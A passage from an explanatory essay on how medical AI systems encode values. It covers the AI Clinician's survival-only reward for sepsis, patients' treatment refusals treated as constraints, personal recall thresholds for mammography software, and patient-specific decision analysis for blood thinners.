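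The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and used 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, to sort patients at each step into 750 states of health. In each state, the program could choose from 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, except those that doctors had rarely used. It received 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died. No other outcome affected the score, so the program earned the same 100 points for a survivor who returned to work as for one who never again recognised their family.

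The researchers also removed patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, because their doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival and including them would have skewed what the program learned. This was statistically sensible, but it meant that, as far as the researchers could manage, the program learned only from patients whose care already had the goal the researchers had chosen. The filter was also incomplete. It caught only patients who had received vasopressors, came off them at the end of the recorded period and died within a day. A patient who refused vasopressors from the start and then died would have stayed in the data, as apparent evidence that withholding vasopressors causes death.

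On average, the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. The researchers estimated the value of its decisions at 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, and the value of the doctors' decisions at 56.9. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the program recommended.

The main criticism was of those estimates. Since nobody could let an untested program treat patients, the researchers used weighted importance sampling, which scores a program using the patients whose doctors happened to act as it would have done. Jeter and colleagues found that under this method, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone usually beat the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that such a policy can only be scored on patients who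 needed no drugs, who are the healthiest, whereas the AI Clinician gave more vasopressor than doctors did. This answers the charge that the program does nothing, but it also means the method can give a high score to a policy that would kill people, so the 84.5 is weak evidence by itself.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons their records only partly capture, a related problem for the whole field. A patient's refusal may be one of those reasons.

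### What trials and later systems have found

In June 2026 Peake and colleagues published a trial of roughly the strategy that the AI Clinician favoured. They randomly assigned 1,000 patients with septic shock to either less fluid and early vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. Both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. By day 90, 16.4% of the early vasopressor group and 14.4% of the fluids group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial did not test the program itself, which adjusts doses to each patient and might still beat a general strategy. But the result removes one reason to trust the program, namely that its average advice pointed towards better treatment.

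A later system had similar results. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The program would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it from doctors, and would typically have started it at a lower norepinephrine dose (0.20 rather than 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute). When doctors' decisions matched the program's, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower.

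HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) describes a subsequent randomised trial that tested starting vasopressin earlier, with 3,959 patients. Patients started the drug at a median dose of 0.14 under the earlier strategy and 0.34 under the later one, a gap much like the one between the program and the doctors. Within 28 days, 31.8% of patients in the earlier group and 33.0% in the later group had died, which was not a significant reduction. The trial used a simple dose threshold, whereas the program's rule also considers how ill the patient is, so the rule itself remains untested.

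*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied what doctors do with such advice. The program ranked 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor by predicted risk of death in hospital. In the records of 6,928 patients, its choices scored better than the doctors' overall, but not in some kinds of complex case, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

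The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians a set of complex cases and had five sepsis experts rate every possible choice. The physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without the program and 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation from it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Many of them instead adjusted a poor recommendation to a similar but better treatment.

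These results also bear on McDougall's worry that a ranked list steers the people who read it. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians who had not seen it, and the effect was about as strong when the advice was poor. However, they were correcting medical errors, which they could detect from the case. They could not have learned from a blood test that the patient had different priorities.

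Researchers have run the AI Clinician on patient data shown to off-duty doctors. The trial registry lists Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, a small bedside study, as not yet enrolling. The study would test whether the program can run in real time, to prepare for a trial of whether it helps patients.

### The argument for survival

A program can have the right objective and still predict poorly, so none of this counts against survival as a goal. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival because "this is what matters to patients", and a fuller case is easy to make. Nearly everyone in septic shock wants above all to live. Survival is easy to count, so outsiders can check whether a program achieves it. Nobody has to ask patients what they want, so the wording of a question cannot distort their answers. The program also applies the same standard to every patient, whatever a doctor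 may think of that patient's life. When a patient cannot speak and needs treatment immediately, the program should therefore rank treatments by survival.

### Whether patients want survival first

Fried, Bradley and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding the Treatment Preferences of Seriously Ill Patients*, interviewed 226 people aged 60 or over with cancer, heart failure or lung disease. Of these, 98.7% wanted a low-burden treatment if it would restore their current health and they would die without it. But 74.4% of those people would refuse it if survival meant severe physical impairment, and 88.8% would refuse it if survival meant severe cognitive impairment.

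Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2016) asked 180 patients a similar question in *States Worse Than Death Among Hospitalized Patients With Serious Illnesses*. Close to 70% rated incontinence of bladder and bowel as equal to or worse than death, and about as many said the same of depending on a breathing machine. More than half said it of being confused all the time. On the utility scale, these patients valued survival in these states at 0 or less, whereas the AI Clinician gives it the maximum value.

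Sepsis does leave some survivors in such states. Iwashyna, Ely and colleagues (2010), in *Long-term Cognitive Impairment and Functional Disability Among Survivors of Severe Sepsis*, used a long-running survey of older Americans that had tested people before they fell ill. After severe sepsis, the share with moderate to severe cognitive impairment rose by 10.6 percentage points. Survivors who had needed no help with daily tasks, such as dressing or handling money, lost the ability to do about one and a half of them on average. Other hospital stays had no clear effect on cognitive impairment and led to fewer new limitations.

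These figures weaken the claim that everyone wants survival first, but by less than it might seem. Most survivors do not develop severe cognitive impairment. The patients in the two interview studies were only imagining disability, and people often cope with it better than they expected. Similarly, patients treated for laryngeal cancer ranked their voice well below where healthy people ranked it. Fried's participants were also judging an outcome that was sure to happen, whereas a patient with sepsis faces only a risk of it. Many people who would refuse a treatment that was sure to leave them impaired would accept a 10% chance of impairment in exchange for a good chance of going home.

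The case for a single target of survival depends mainly on whether the available treatments trade survival against function. Hardly anyone has a view on whether their blood pressure should be maintained with two litres of fluid or with one litre and norepinephrine. If the dose that saves the most lives also leaves the fewest people disabled, survival alone will rank the options correctly for everyone. Patients' values usually matter earlier, in the decision whether to have intensive care at all.

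Nobody can yet be confident that doses never involve such a trade, because few researchers have looked. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on survivors' later thinking or function, and a program cannot account for outcomes missing from its training data. *Effects of an early restrictive versus liberal fluid strategy* (2026) reports a trial that set out to measure long-term function, and describes the effect of fluid strategy on such outcomes as unknown.

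### How well survival can be measured

One advantage of survival as a target is that deaths are hard to miscount. Komorowski and colleagues point out that treatments that improve short-term targets, such as blood pressure or urine output, can worsen survival. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a substitute target can mislead. It rewards programs for lowering a standard score of organ failure, but part of that score depends on the dose of vasopressor. A program could therefore improve the score by cutting the dose, even if the patient's heart was working no better.

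A survival target must also specify when survival is measured. The Boston records included deaths up to 90 days, but the larger test set had only deaths in hospital, so the researchers used hospital deaths. In Boston, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% within 90 days, so about two in five deaths within 90 days came after discharge. A program judged on hospital deaths would count the patients who died after discharge as successes, including any who were sent home to die.

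Researchers also use outcomes other than survival when they think survival misses something. Peake and colleagues counted days alive and out of hospital, and gave 0 to anyone who died before day 90. A patient who spent two months at home and died on day 80 therefore scored the same as one who died on the first night. This is defensible in a trial, but those two months at home may matter a great deal to the patient.

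### Whether a fixed target avoids distortion

A program that does not interview patients or relatives cannot be misled by their answers to leading questions. That risk is a sound reason to distrust a hurried interview with a feverish patient or a frightened relative. But the designers' choices can still change the result. Kalimouttou and colleagues rewarded their program for a mixture of survival, blood pressure, organ function and other measures, which they weighted without asking patients. When they weighted every part equally, again without asking patients, the results were no longer statistically significant.

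The way advice is presented also affects doctors' choices. Sivaraman and colleagues showed some physicians the treatments with the highest predicted mortality, as options to avoid, instead of the single best treatment. Those physicians chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than the 56.3% with a direct recommendation, although the same program produced both kinds of advice. A fixed target protects the patient's answers from distortion, but the presentation of advice can still distort the doctor's decision.

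### One standard for every patient

The best reason for a common standard is that it protects people whose lives others undervalue. A doctor may assume that a man with a severe disability has little to live for, and a program that weighted survival by quality of life could build that assumption into every recommendation. Counting each survival equally keeps other people's estimates of a patient's quality of life from lowering the value assigned to saving that patient.

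The argument for treating all patients alike has much less force when the judgement is the patient's own. Suppose a woman spent three weeks on a ventilator last year and has since put in writing that she will never accept one again. Treating her like everyone else would mean recommending the ventilator, which would not respect her as an equal.

Sepsis research has mostly left out patients whose treatment was limited or withdrawn. The AI Clinician's developers removed patients whose treatment was withdrawn, and *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the same rule. Peake and colleagues excluded people with limits on their care, and acknowledge that these made up a sizeable proportion. Imperial College London's bedside study will admit only patients who are to receive full treatment, with no instruction such as "not for vasopressors".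 Each exclusion is reasonable in research, but a hospital has to treat everyone, and together the exclusions mean that the evidence for a single target comes from patients who had set no limits or whose limits nobody had recorded.

### Treatment limits as constraints

A middle position keeps survival as the only target but excludes from the ranking any treatment the patient has refused. The refusal is then a constraint, which no predicted gain in survival can override. A designer might instead give the refusal a weight by subtracting points from the refused treatment, which could then still rank first if its predicted gain were large enough.

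Take the woman who has refused a ventilator, and suppose that she now has sepsis and pneumonia. With invented figures, her options are:

| Treatment | Chance of survival | Score if a ventilator costs 20 points | Rank if refusal is a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics and fluids | 40% | 40 | Second |
| The same, with vasopressors | 55% | 55 | First |
| The same, with vasopressors and a ventilator | 70% | 50 | Removed |

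Ranking by survival alone puts the ventilator first, while the penalty and the constraint both put vasopressors first. The penalty and the constraint can still lead to different recommendations when the forecast changes. If a new test result raises the forecast survival with a ventilator to 80%, its score after the 20-point penalty is 60. That beats the 55 for vasopressors, so the weighted program recommends the treatment she refused. The constraint still rules that treatment out. A penalty of 100 points would never be outweighed either, so it would work the same way as a constraint.

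The difference matters because she refused the ventilator knowing that it might save her life, as competent adults in many countries are entitled to do. She was not estimating that it is 20 points worse than it looks. Survival is still useful for choosing among the treatments she accepts, since it ranks vasopressors above fluids alone. This is an advantage over excluding her from the program, because she still needs the right dose of everything else.

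If a patient has refused vasopressors, the designers of a program like the AI Clinician would have to remove them from every future step and recalculate the whole plan. Hiding the 20 of 25 combinations that include vasopressors, which leaves only the five levels of fluid, would not be enough, because the program's estimate for each choice assumes that the best treatment will follow at later steps. It might recommend little fluid now because its plan starts vasopressors in four hours. Even the recalculated forecasts would be unreliable, because most patients in the records who received no vasopressors did not need them.

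Constraints can also rule out treatment that a patient would accept. The woman may have meant that she would never again accept weeks on a ventilator, and might have agreed to two days. Alice's wishes were similarly conditional. Whoever records a limit should therefore ask what it is meant to prevent. The patient, or someone with the authority to speak for her, must be able to lift the limit, but a better forecast does not authorize the program to do so.

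Limits on outcomes are even harder to apply. Someone may write that they do not want to live if they can no longer recognise their family. Every treatment, including the best, carries some risk of that outcome, so a literal ban would rule out all treatment. The program would again need a weight, in this case how large a risk of that outcome the patient would accept for a given chance of recovery. If nobody asked while the patient could answer, someone has to either estimate the weight from what is known about the patient or keep treating for survival until the patient wakes or the prognosis becomes clearer.

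## Breast screening: who sets the threshold for action

The developers of the AI Clinician stated its objective, which was 100 points for each survivor. Software that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, only estimates how likely an image is to show cancer. The screening service must then either recall the woman for more tests, which may include a biopsy (taking a sample of tissue), or send her home until the next round. Someone has to choose the decision threshold, the probability above which the service recalls her. That choice serves as the objective, because it sets how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more cancer.

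In 2022 the philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the biomedical engineer Abhinav Jha argued in *Nature Medicine* that developers should not set the threshold for everyone. They describe software with a built-in threshold of, say, 70%, which shows the doctor the words "recall recommended" and hides the probability. McDougall made the same objection to Watson for Oncology, but here it applies to software that appears only to predict.

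### How values determine the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a woman has cancer. Let *H* be the harm of an unnecessary recall, such as worry, lost time and perhaps a biopsy, and let *B* be the benefit of catching a cancer that the service would otherwise have missed. Compared with sending her home, a recall has:

- an expected gain of *p* × *B*
- an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *H*

Recall is the better choice when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, which happens when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*). This threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, so *H* can be set at 1.

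Suppose that Joan thinks catching a cancer is worth 9 unnecessary recalls, and Carol thinks it is worth 49. Joan's threshold is 1/10, or 10%, and Carol's is 1/50, or 2%. If the software gives both of them a 5% probability of cancer, the sums are:

| | Threshold | Expected gain from recall | Expected cost of recall | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan (*B* = 9) | 10% | 0.45 | 0.95 | No recall |
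| Carol (*B* = 49) | 2% | 2.45 | 0.95 | Recall |

By the same formula, a 70% threshold makes sense only for someone who thinks an unnecessary recall is more than twice as bad as a missed cancer. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article based on an interview with Creel, suggests 90% for a patient who is keen to avoid treatment, which would make an unnecessary recall nine times as bad. Hardly anyone thinks that about a second scan, though some might about major surgery. Screening services recall women at much lower probabilities. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Australia about 500 of every 10,000 women screened are recalled, and about 60 of those have cancer. Recalled women therefore have a 12% chance of cancer on average, and those with the least suspicious images have a lower chance,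 so the threshold must be below 12%.

*B* is also an average, because finding a cancer does not always help. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment without benefit. A woman who worries about this will give *B* a lower value, which raises her threshold.

### Six ways to combine software, doctor and patient

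Birch and colleagues compare six pathways from the mammogram to the decision. They recommend further research on pathways A and B but have concerns about the other four.

| Pathway | What the AI produces | What the doctor does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A probability | Reads the image and makes a recommendation that fits the patient's stated values | Respects values and likely to have patients' support |
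| B | A recommendation that fits the patient's stated values | Reads the image and accepts or overturns the recommendation | Same as A |
| C | A probability | Reads the image and makes a recommendation without knowing the patient's values | Erodes trust, because nobody considers her values |
| D | A recommendation based on a fixed threshold | Reads the image and accepts or overturns the recommendation | Same as C |
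| E | A recommendation based on a fixed threshold | Nothing | Likely to damage trust severely, because it leaves out both the doctor and her values |
| F | A recommendation that fits the patient's stated values | Nothing | Respects values, but the lack of a doctor is likely to undermine trust at present |

Pathway C shows that removing the built-in threshold is not enough. Doctors who see "5%" still have to decide what to do, and those who don't know the patient's values will use their own thresholds. *The threshold model revisited* suggests that doctors probably act on different thresholds, and that this helps explain why medical practice varies so much. Pathway C would therefore replace one developer's judgement with the judgements of many doctors, much as women in Rapid City were treated according to their surgeon's view of mastectomy.

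Pathway A keeps the evidence separate from the values, which avoids Di Nucci's worry that a combined score would be opaque. It also requires more of doctors, and Birch and colleagues accept that some may be unwilling or unprepared to do it. In Pathway B, the system does the arithmetic for them, but the screen could still show a 5% probability beside Carol's threshold of 2%.

### Asking women about their values

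To learn these values, Birch and colleagues propose a questionnaire that women would complete at the screening appointment or earlier. They model it on forms that ask investors how far they agree with statements about risk, such as that they would accept a lower return if it were steadier. The medical version would cover false alarms, missed cancers, overdiagnosis, too much or too little treatment, and the value of extra years of life at different levels of quality. One sample statement is that the patient would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than risk missing a cancer. Patients could also override their usual answers on a particular occasion, just as a normally bold investor might want to be careful once.

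Agreeing with a statement on the questionnaire does not specify a threshold. A woman who answers "strongly agree" might have a threshold of 2% or 5%, and the developer would have to decide which, which would bring back the hidden judgement the questionnaire was supposed to remove. It would be better to ask about the trade-off directly. For example, if one woman in a group of 50 has cancer and nobody knows which, should the service recall all 50? Anyone who says yes has a threshold of 2% or lower. The wording could still influence the answer, as Birch and colleagues acknowledge.

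Women's answers may also not reflect their views. In *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms*, researchers asked women in eight discussion groups to pick the statements about screening AI that they cared about most and least. In the discussion that followed, the women often added qualifications that contradicted their choices. A form completed alone in a waiting room would not record those qualifications.

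Pillay, Guitard and colleagues (2024), in *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, reviewed 82 studies for a Canadian guideline panel. They concluded, with low certainty, that most women accept at least a few hundred false alarms, including 10 to 15 that lead to a biopsy, to prevent one death from breast cancer. With moderate certainty, they found that most would probably accept up to six cases of overdiagnosis per death prevented, although some participants may not have fully understood overdiagnosis. These figures suggest that many women have low thresholds, but they do not show how low, because no study looked for the largest number of false alarms that women would accept.

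### What patients have said about AI

Birch and colleagues cite a large Dutch survey in which the public did not support AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. They also surveyed advocates affiliated with three American universities (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2021, *Survey of patient advocacy groups regarding the use of AI*). Most were comfortable with AI only if a person also read the image. Most also disliked the idea that a doctor or an algorithm might hide uncertainty from them, or deal with it without considering their values.

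Later surveys also show a preference for a human reader. Epocrates' *Majority of patients comfortable with AI as a second reader* (2025) reports that 71% of 518 American screening patients wanted AI as a second reader alongside a radiologist, and only 4.4% would accept AI alone. When Pearce and colleagues asked 802 Australians to choose between hypothetical screening programmes, 42% were strongly against AI, 40% favoured it if it improved accuracy, and 18% had concerns.

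These results count against pathways E and F but provide little evidence about whether women want a personal threshold. The Australian study varied the AI's role, accuracy and ownership, whose data it had learned from, privacy, and the wait for results, but not who set the threshold. The evidence for a personal threshold comes mainly from the advocates, who are probably more interested in medical decisions than most patients.

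### Attitude to risk

The formula assumes that a woman gives each outcome a weight equal to its probability. Buchak (2016), in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, argues that a rational person need not do so. Imagine two people who would both rather have $50 for certain than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. One needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket home, so her choice depends on what the money is worth to her. The other values every dollar equally but dislikes taking chances, so that choice depends on an attitude to risk. Standard expected utility theory has to explain both choices by the value of the money.

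In Buchak's theory, cautious people give better outcomes less weight than their probability, and risk-seeking people give them more. Suppose Ellen has the same values as Joan, with *H* at 1 and *B* at 9, but is cautious. If the software puts her probability of cancer at 7%, the better outcome, having no cancer, has a probability of 0.93. Suppose Ellen squares this number to get its weight, which is about 0.865. That leaves a weight of 0.135 for cancer, so she decides as Joan would at 13.5% and wants to be recalled, whereas Joan would not want to be recalled at 7%.

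Ellen's threshold is about 5.1%, and Joan's is 10%. A third woman with the same values, who took the square root instead of squaring, would have a threshold of 19%. A questionnaire that measured only *H* and *B* would lead to the same advice for all three.

Not everyone accepts Buchak's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of rational choice and lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to it. Defenders of expected utility argue that it can accommodate preferences like Ellen's. But both sides can agree that she prefers to be recalled at 7%, so to follow her preferences, a service needs to know more than how she rates the outcomes.

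A patient's attitude to risk is hard to measure because the gamble usually used to measure utility reflects both the patient's values and their caution. If the patient who rated life without a voice at 0.8 squares probabilities, as Ellen does, the true value is 0.64. Buchak therefore recommends first measuring utilities another way, then using choices between gambles to measure the attitude to risk. She also warns that people take different risks with health than with money, so a form designed for investors would need new questions, not just new wording.

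For a single borderline mammogram, the service may not need to know why Carol's threshold is low. The reason could be a high *B* or caution, and the service should recall her either way. The reason matters more if doctors reuse her profile for a later decision, such as whether to have chemotherapy, where the outcomes differ but her caution may be the same.

### How screening services choose thresholds now

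Recent studies have mostly set thresholds based on recall rates and workload. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's software in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where two people read each mammogram and an arbitration panel settles disagreements. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each screening service to find as many cancers as possible within limits the clinics could tolerate.

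The researchers then ran the software at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. At the two services that ran these sites, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds so that the software would flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader and arbitration would stay below 2.5 times its usual level. The new rates were 6.7% and 10%, and one service still missed the target.

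Nobody in this process had to say how many unnecessary recalls were acceptable for each cancer caught. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that whether to favor finding more cancers or raising fewer false alarms is still an open question.

Human readers could also overrule the software. In a companion study, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, pairs of readers arbitrated past cases and overruled the software on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged. Of these women's cancers, 80 had originally been found only after that screening round. Setting a personal threshold in the software would achieve little if the readers then applied a threshold of their own.

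In Sweden, a trial of 105,934 women used AI for a different decision, how many radiologists should read each mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and those that scored 10 went to two radiologists instead of one. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's aim of showing that AI was no worse. This is good evidence for using AI to direct radiologists' attention, but radiologists still set the threshold for recall by their own judgement.

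Researchers also set thresholds with statistical rules that look neutral. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested commercial software on 22,673 Swiss mammograms and chose thresholds with the Youden index, which picks the score that maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy women not flagged). Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, showed that this rule contains a value judgement that depends on how common the disease is. The rule sets the threshold equal to the share of people who have the disease.

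The Swiss data included 130 cancers, or 0.57% of mammograms. Under the index, one missed cancer therefore counts as much as about 173 unnecessary recalls, well above even Carol's 49. If a quarter of the women had cancer, it would count as much as three, although nobody's values had changed. With one threshold for all machines, the software flagged 18.6% of the mammograms, while the actual programme recalled 3.1%. This was a simulation, and Blum and colleagues note that in practice radiologists would have to review the flagged images.

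### Scores that are not probabilities

A personal threshold of 2% is useful only if the software's output is a real probability. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's score was not perfectly calibrated, meaning it did not exactly match how often women had cancer. In the Swiss study, scores ran from 0 to 100 and depended heavily on the machine that took the image. Cancers found at screening had a median score of 75 on Siemens machines and 28 on Philips machines. With a single threshold of 23, the software missed 12 of the 33 cancers radiologists had found on Philips machines, but only 2 of 62 on Siemens machines. Carol's stated values would make little difference if the clinic's choice of machine could change her score that much.

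Developers would therefore have to convert scores into probabilities, and check them on each type of machine, before offering pathway A or B. Even then, a precise figure could be misleading. Birch and colleagues suggest showing a range when the training data were few or unrepresentative. If the software's 5% could be anything from 1% to 12%, Joan might need a recall after all and Carol might not, and both should know that.

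### Women with no preference

Birch and colleagues accept that the software needs a sensible default threshold for women who do not want to answer or have no view. This group could be large, because few people know the facts they would need to form a view. Only 16% of participants in the Australian study fully knew how many women are recalled and how many of those have cancer.

The default is a fixed objective for every woman who leaves the form blank, so it needs as much justification as a threshold for everyone. It would be better based on the choices of well-informed women of a similar age than on the Youden index, which Smits warns against using by default. A recall rate chosen to suit the clinic's staffing does not justify the default. The relative weight given to the two errors need not be exact, since Smits points out that a rough judgement of which is worse can be enough to guide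 the choice. The service should also publish this weighting, so that a woman who disagrees can ask for a different one.

### Whether a public programme needs one threshold

A public programme has reasons to use the same threshold for everyone. Recalls take up staff time, and Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30%. If Carol is recalled at 2%, a woman with a much more suspicious image may wait longer. A common threshold also makes it easier to compare services and to notice when the software starts to go wrong.

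Existing breast screening programmes already run with more than one threshold for recall, though for practical reasons. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, recall rates at the five services ranged from 3.2% to 4.9%, and national targets allow 2.3 times as many referrals after a first screen, when there are no earlier images for comparison, than after later screens. Limited capacity is a reason to restrict the total number of recalls, but a service could do that while letting individual thresholds vary.

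The stronger argument for a single threshold is that women's preferences might differ very little. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (2010) recommends a separate threshold for each patient, but adds that asking every patient would be impractical if most answers fell within a small range. Pillay and colleagues found at least some variation in the trade-offs women accept, and possibly a lot among women in their 40s. Nobody has yet shown how much of this variation would change a recall decision.

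Individual values might matter only for borderline images. If nearly all women had thresholds between 2% and 10%, a service could recall everyone above 10% and nobody below 2%, and consult personal values only in between. Asking only the women in that range would save time, but it would also tell them that their mammogram looked suspicious, causing some of the worry they might have wanted to avoid. The service would therefore have to ask every woman before her scan, even though it would never use many of the answers.

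## Blood thinners and birth after caesarean: recommendations computed from stated values

For breast screening, Birch and colleagues only proposed asking women about their values. For two other decisions, researchers have asked real patients and computed a recommendation from each person's answers. One is whether people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, should take a blood thinner. The other is whether a woman who has had a caesarean should plan another or try for a vaginal birth. None of this work used machine learning. Researchers listed the possible outcomes and took the probabilities from published evidence, and patients supplied the utilities.

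### How an individual decision analysis works

The method is individual decision analysis, which Montgomery (2004), in *The DiAMOND trial protocol*, breaks into four steps:

1. Draw a tree of the outcomes that could follow from each option.
2. Ask the patient for a utility for each outcome.
3. Add the probability of each outcome.
4. Recommend the option with the highest expected utility.

This is the laryngeal calculation with more outcomes, and with the patient's own numbers in place of an assumed *q*.

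For example, *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (2001), by Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues, gives two-year risks for atrial fibrillation, taken from earlier trials. Of 100 untreated patients, 12 would have a stroke and 3 would bleed severely. Warfarin, then the standard blood thinner, would reduce the strokes to 4 and increase the severe bleeds to 5. The utilities below are medians from 57 patients interviewed for *How patients with atrial fibrillation value different health outcomes*. Suppose that half the strokes are severe, that nobody has two events, and that life without warfarin or any event has a utility of 1.

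| Outcome | Utility | Patients per 100 without warfarin | Patients per 100 with warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stroke or bleed | 1 without warfarin, 0.986 with it | 85 | 91 |
| Severe bleed | 0.880 | 3 | 5 |
| Mild stroke | 0.675 | 6 | 2 |
| Severe stroke | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Expected utility | | 0.917 | 0.955 |

Warfarin has the higher total, and would for anyone with these views who rated life on the drug above about 0.944. But the ratings were highly skewed, because some patients minded the drug far more than the typical patient did. The study's mean utilities were 0.948 for life on warfarin, 0.841 for a bleed, 0.641 for a mild stroke and 0.189 for a severe one. These give totals of 0.921 with warfarin and 0.925 without it, which reverses the recommendation. A designer who used population values instead of asking each patient would have to choose between the mean and the median, and here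 that choice would determine the recommendation.

### Four ways of asking

A difference of one or two hundredths in a utility can change the result, so how researchers obtain the utilities matters. They have four main methods, and a mild stroke can illustrate each.

The simplest method is a rating scale. The interviewer shows the patient a line from 0 for death to 100 for full health and asks, "Where would you put life after a mild stroke?" A mark at 65 gives a utility of 0.65. The calculation assumes that equal distances on the line represent equal differences in value, so moving from 5 to 15 is as great an improvement as moving from 85 to 95. The patient also sacrifices nothing by marking the line, so the mark does not show what he or she would give up to avoid the stroke.

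In a standard gamble, the patient decides whether to risk death for a chance of full health. The interviewer might ask, "You have had a mild stroke. A treatment has a 90% chance of restoring full health and a 10% chance of killing you at once. Would you take it?" If the patient says yes, the interviewer lowers the chance of success and keeps adjusting it until the patient cannot choose between the treatment and living with the stroke. If that happens at 70%, the utility of living with the stroke is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The calculation assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, so a cautious patient, like Ellen in the screening example, would seem to mind the stroke less than she does.

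Asking patients to consider gambles becomes strange when the burden is small. Read literally, the median of 0.986 for warfarin means a typical patient would accept a 1.4% chance of immediate death to avoid taking the drug. Few people have practice judging whether that figure should be 1.4% or 5%, yet in the example it determines which treatment ranks first.

A time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The interviewer asks, "Would you rather live ten years after a mild stroke, or eight years in full health?" and varies the number of healthy years until the patient cannot choose. If that happens at seven years, the utility is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. The calculation treats every year as equally valuable. Patients who care little about the last three years will give them up readily, which makes the stroke look worse than they think it is. Someone like Alice, who wanted to live until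 her grandchild's birth, might refuse to give up any time before that date and trade freely after it.

In a discrete choice experiment, nobody has to name a number. Respondents choose repeatedly between invented treatments, for example:

- Drug A: 4 strokes and 5 severe bleeds per 100 patients
- Drug B: 5 strokes and 2 severe bleeds per 100 patients

A statistical model then finds the weights that best explain the choices. Suppose it gives each stroke a weight of −0.6 and each bleed −0.3, so that one stroke counts as much as two bleeds. Drug A scores 4 × −0.6 + 5 × −0.3 = −3.9, and drug B scores −3.6. In the usual model, the chance that someone picks B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.3), or about 57%.

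This method assumes that people consider every feature and let a gain on one make up for a loss on another. Someone who looks only at strokes breaks that assumption. Cardiovascular Business reported on an online experiment about blood thinners with 341 people who had a history of cardiovascular disease. Two questions checked whether the answers were rational, and only 190 people ended up in the "rational subset". Researchers also usually pool the answers, so the weights describe a group rather than any one patient.

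### What patients with atrial fibrillation wanted

Protheroe, Fahey and colleagues (2000), in *The impact of patients' preferences on the treatment of atrial fibrillation*, used individual decision analysis with patients aged 70 to 85 from eight general practices in the west of England. Of 195 eligible patients, 97 took part. The analysis favoured warfarin for 59 of them (61%), considerably fewer than guidelines would have treated. Agreement between the analysis and the guidelines, measured by kappa, was 0.25 or less, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

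Protheroe and colleagues also compared the results with doctors' prescriptions. The abstract describes the second group below as preferring warfarin, but this must be a mistake, since 59 of the 97 are already in the first group.

| | Prescribed warfarin | Not prescribed warfarin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis favoured warfarin | 31 | 28 | 59 |
| Analysis did not favour warfarin | 17 | 21 | 38 |

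Prescriptions matched the analysis for 52 of the 97 patients, little better than chance. Of the patients whose answers favoured warfarin, 53% had a prescription for it, compared with 45% of the others. Following the analysis would have started 28 people on warfarin and taken 17 off it. Nobody followed it, so the study cannot show whether those 45 patients would have been happier with the computed choice. Half the eligible patients did not take part, and they may have differed from those who did.

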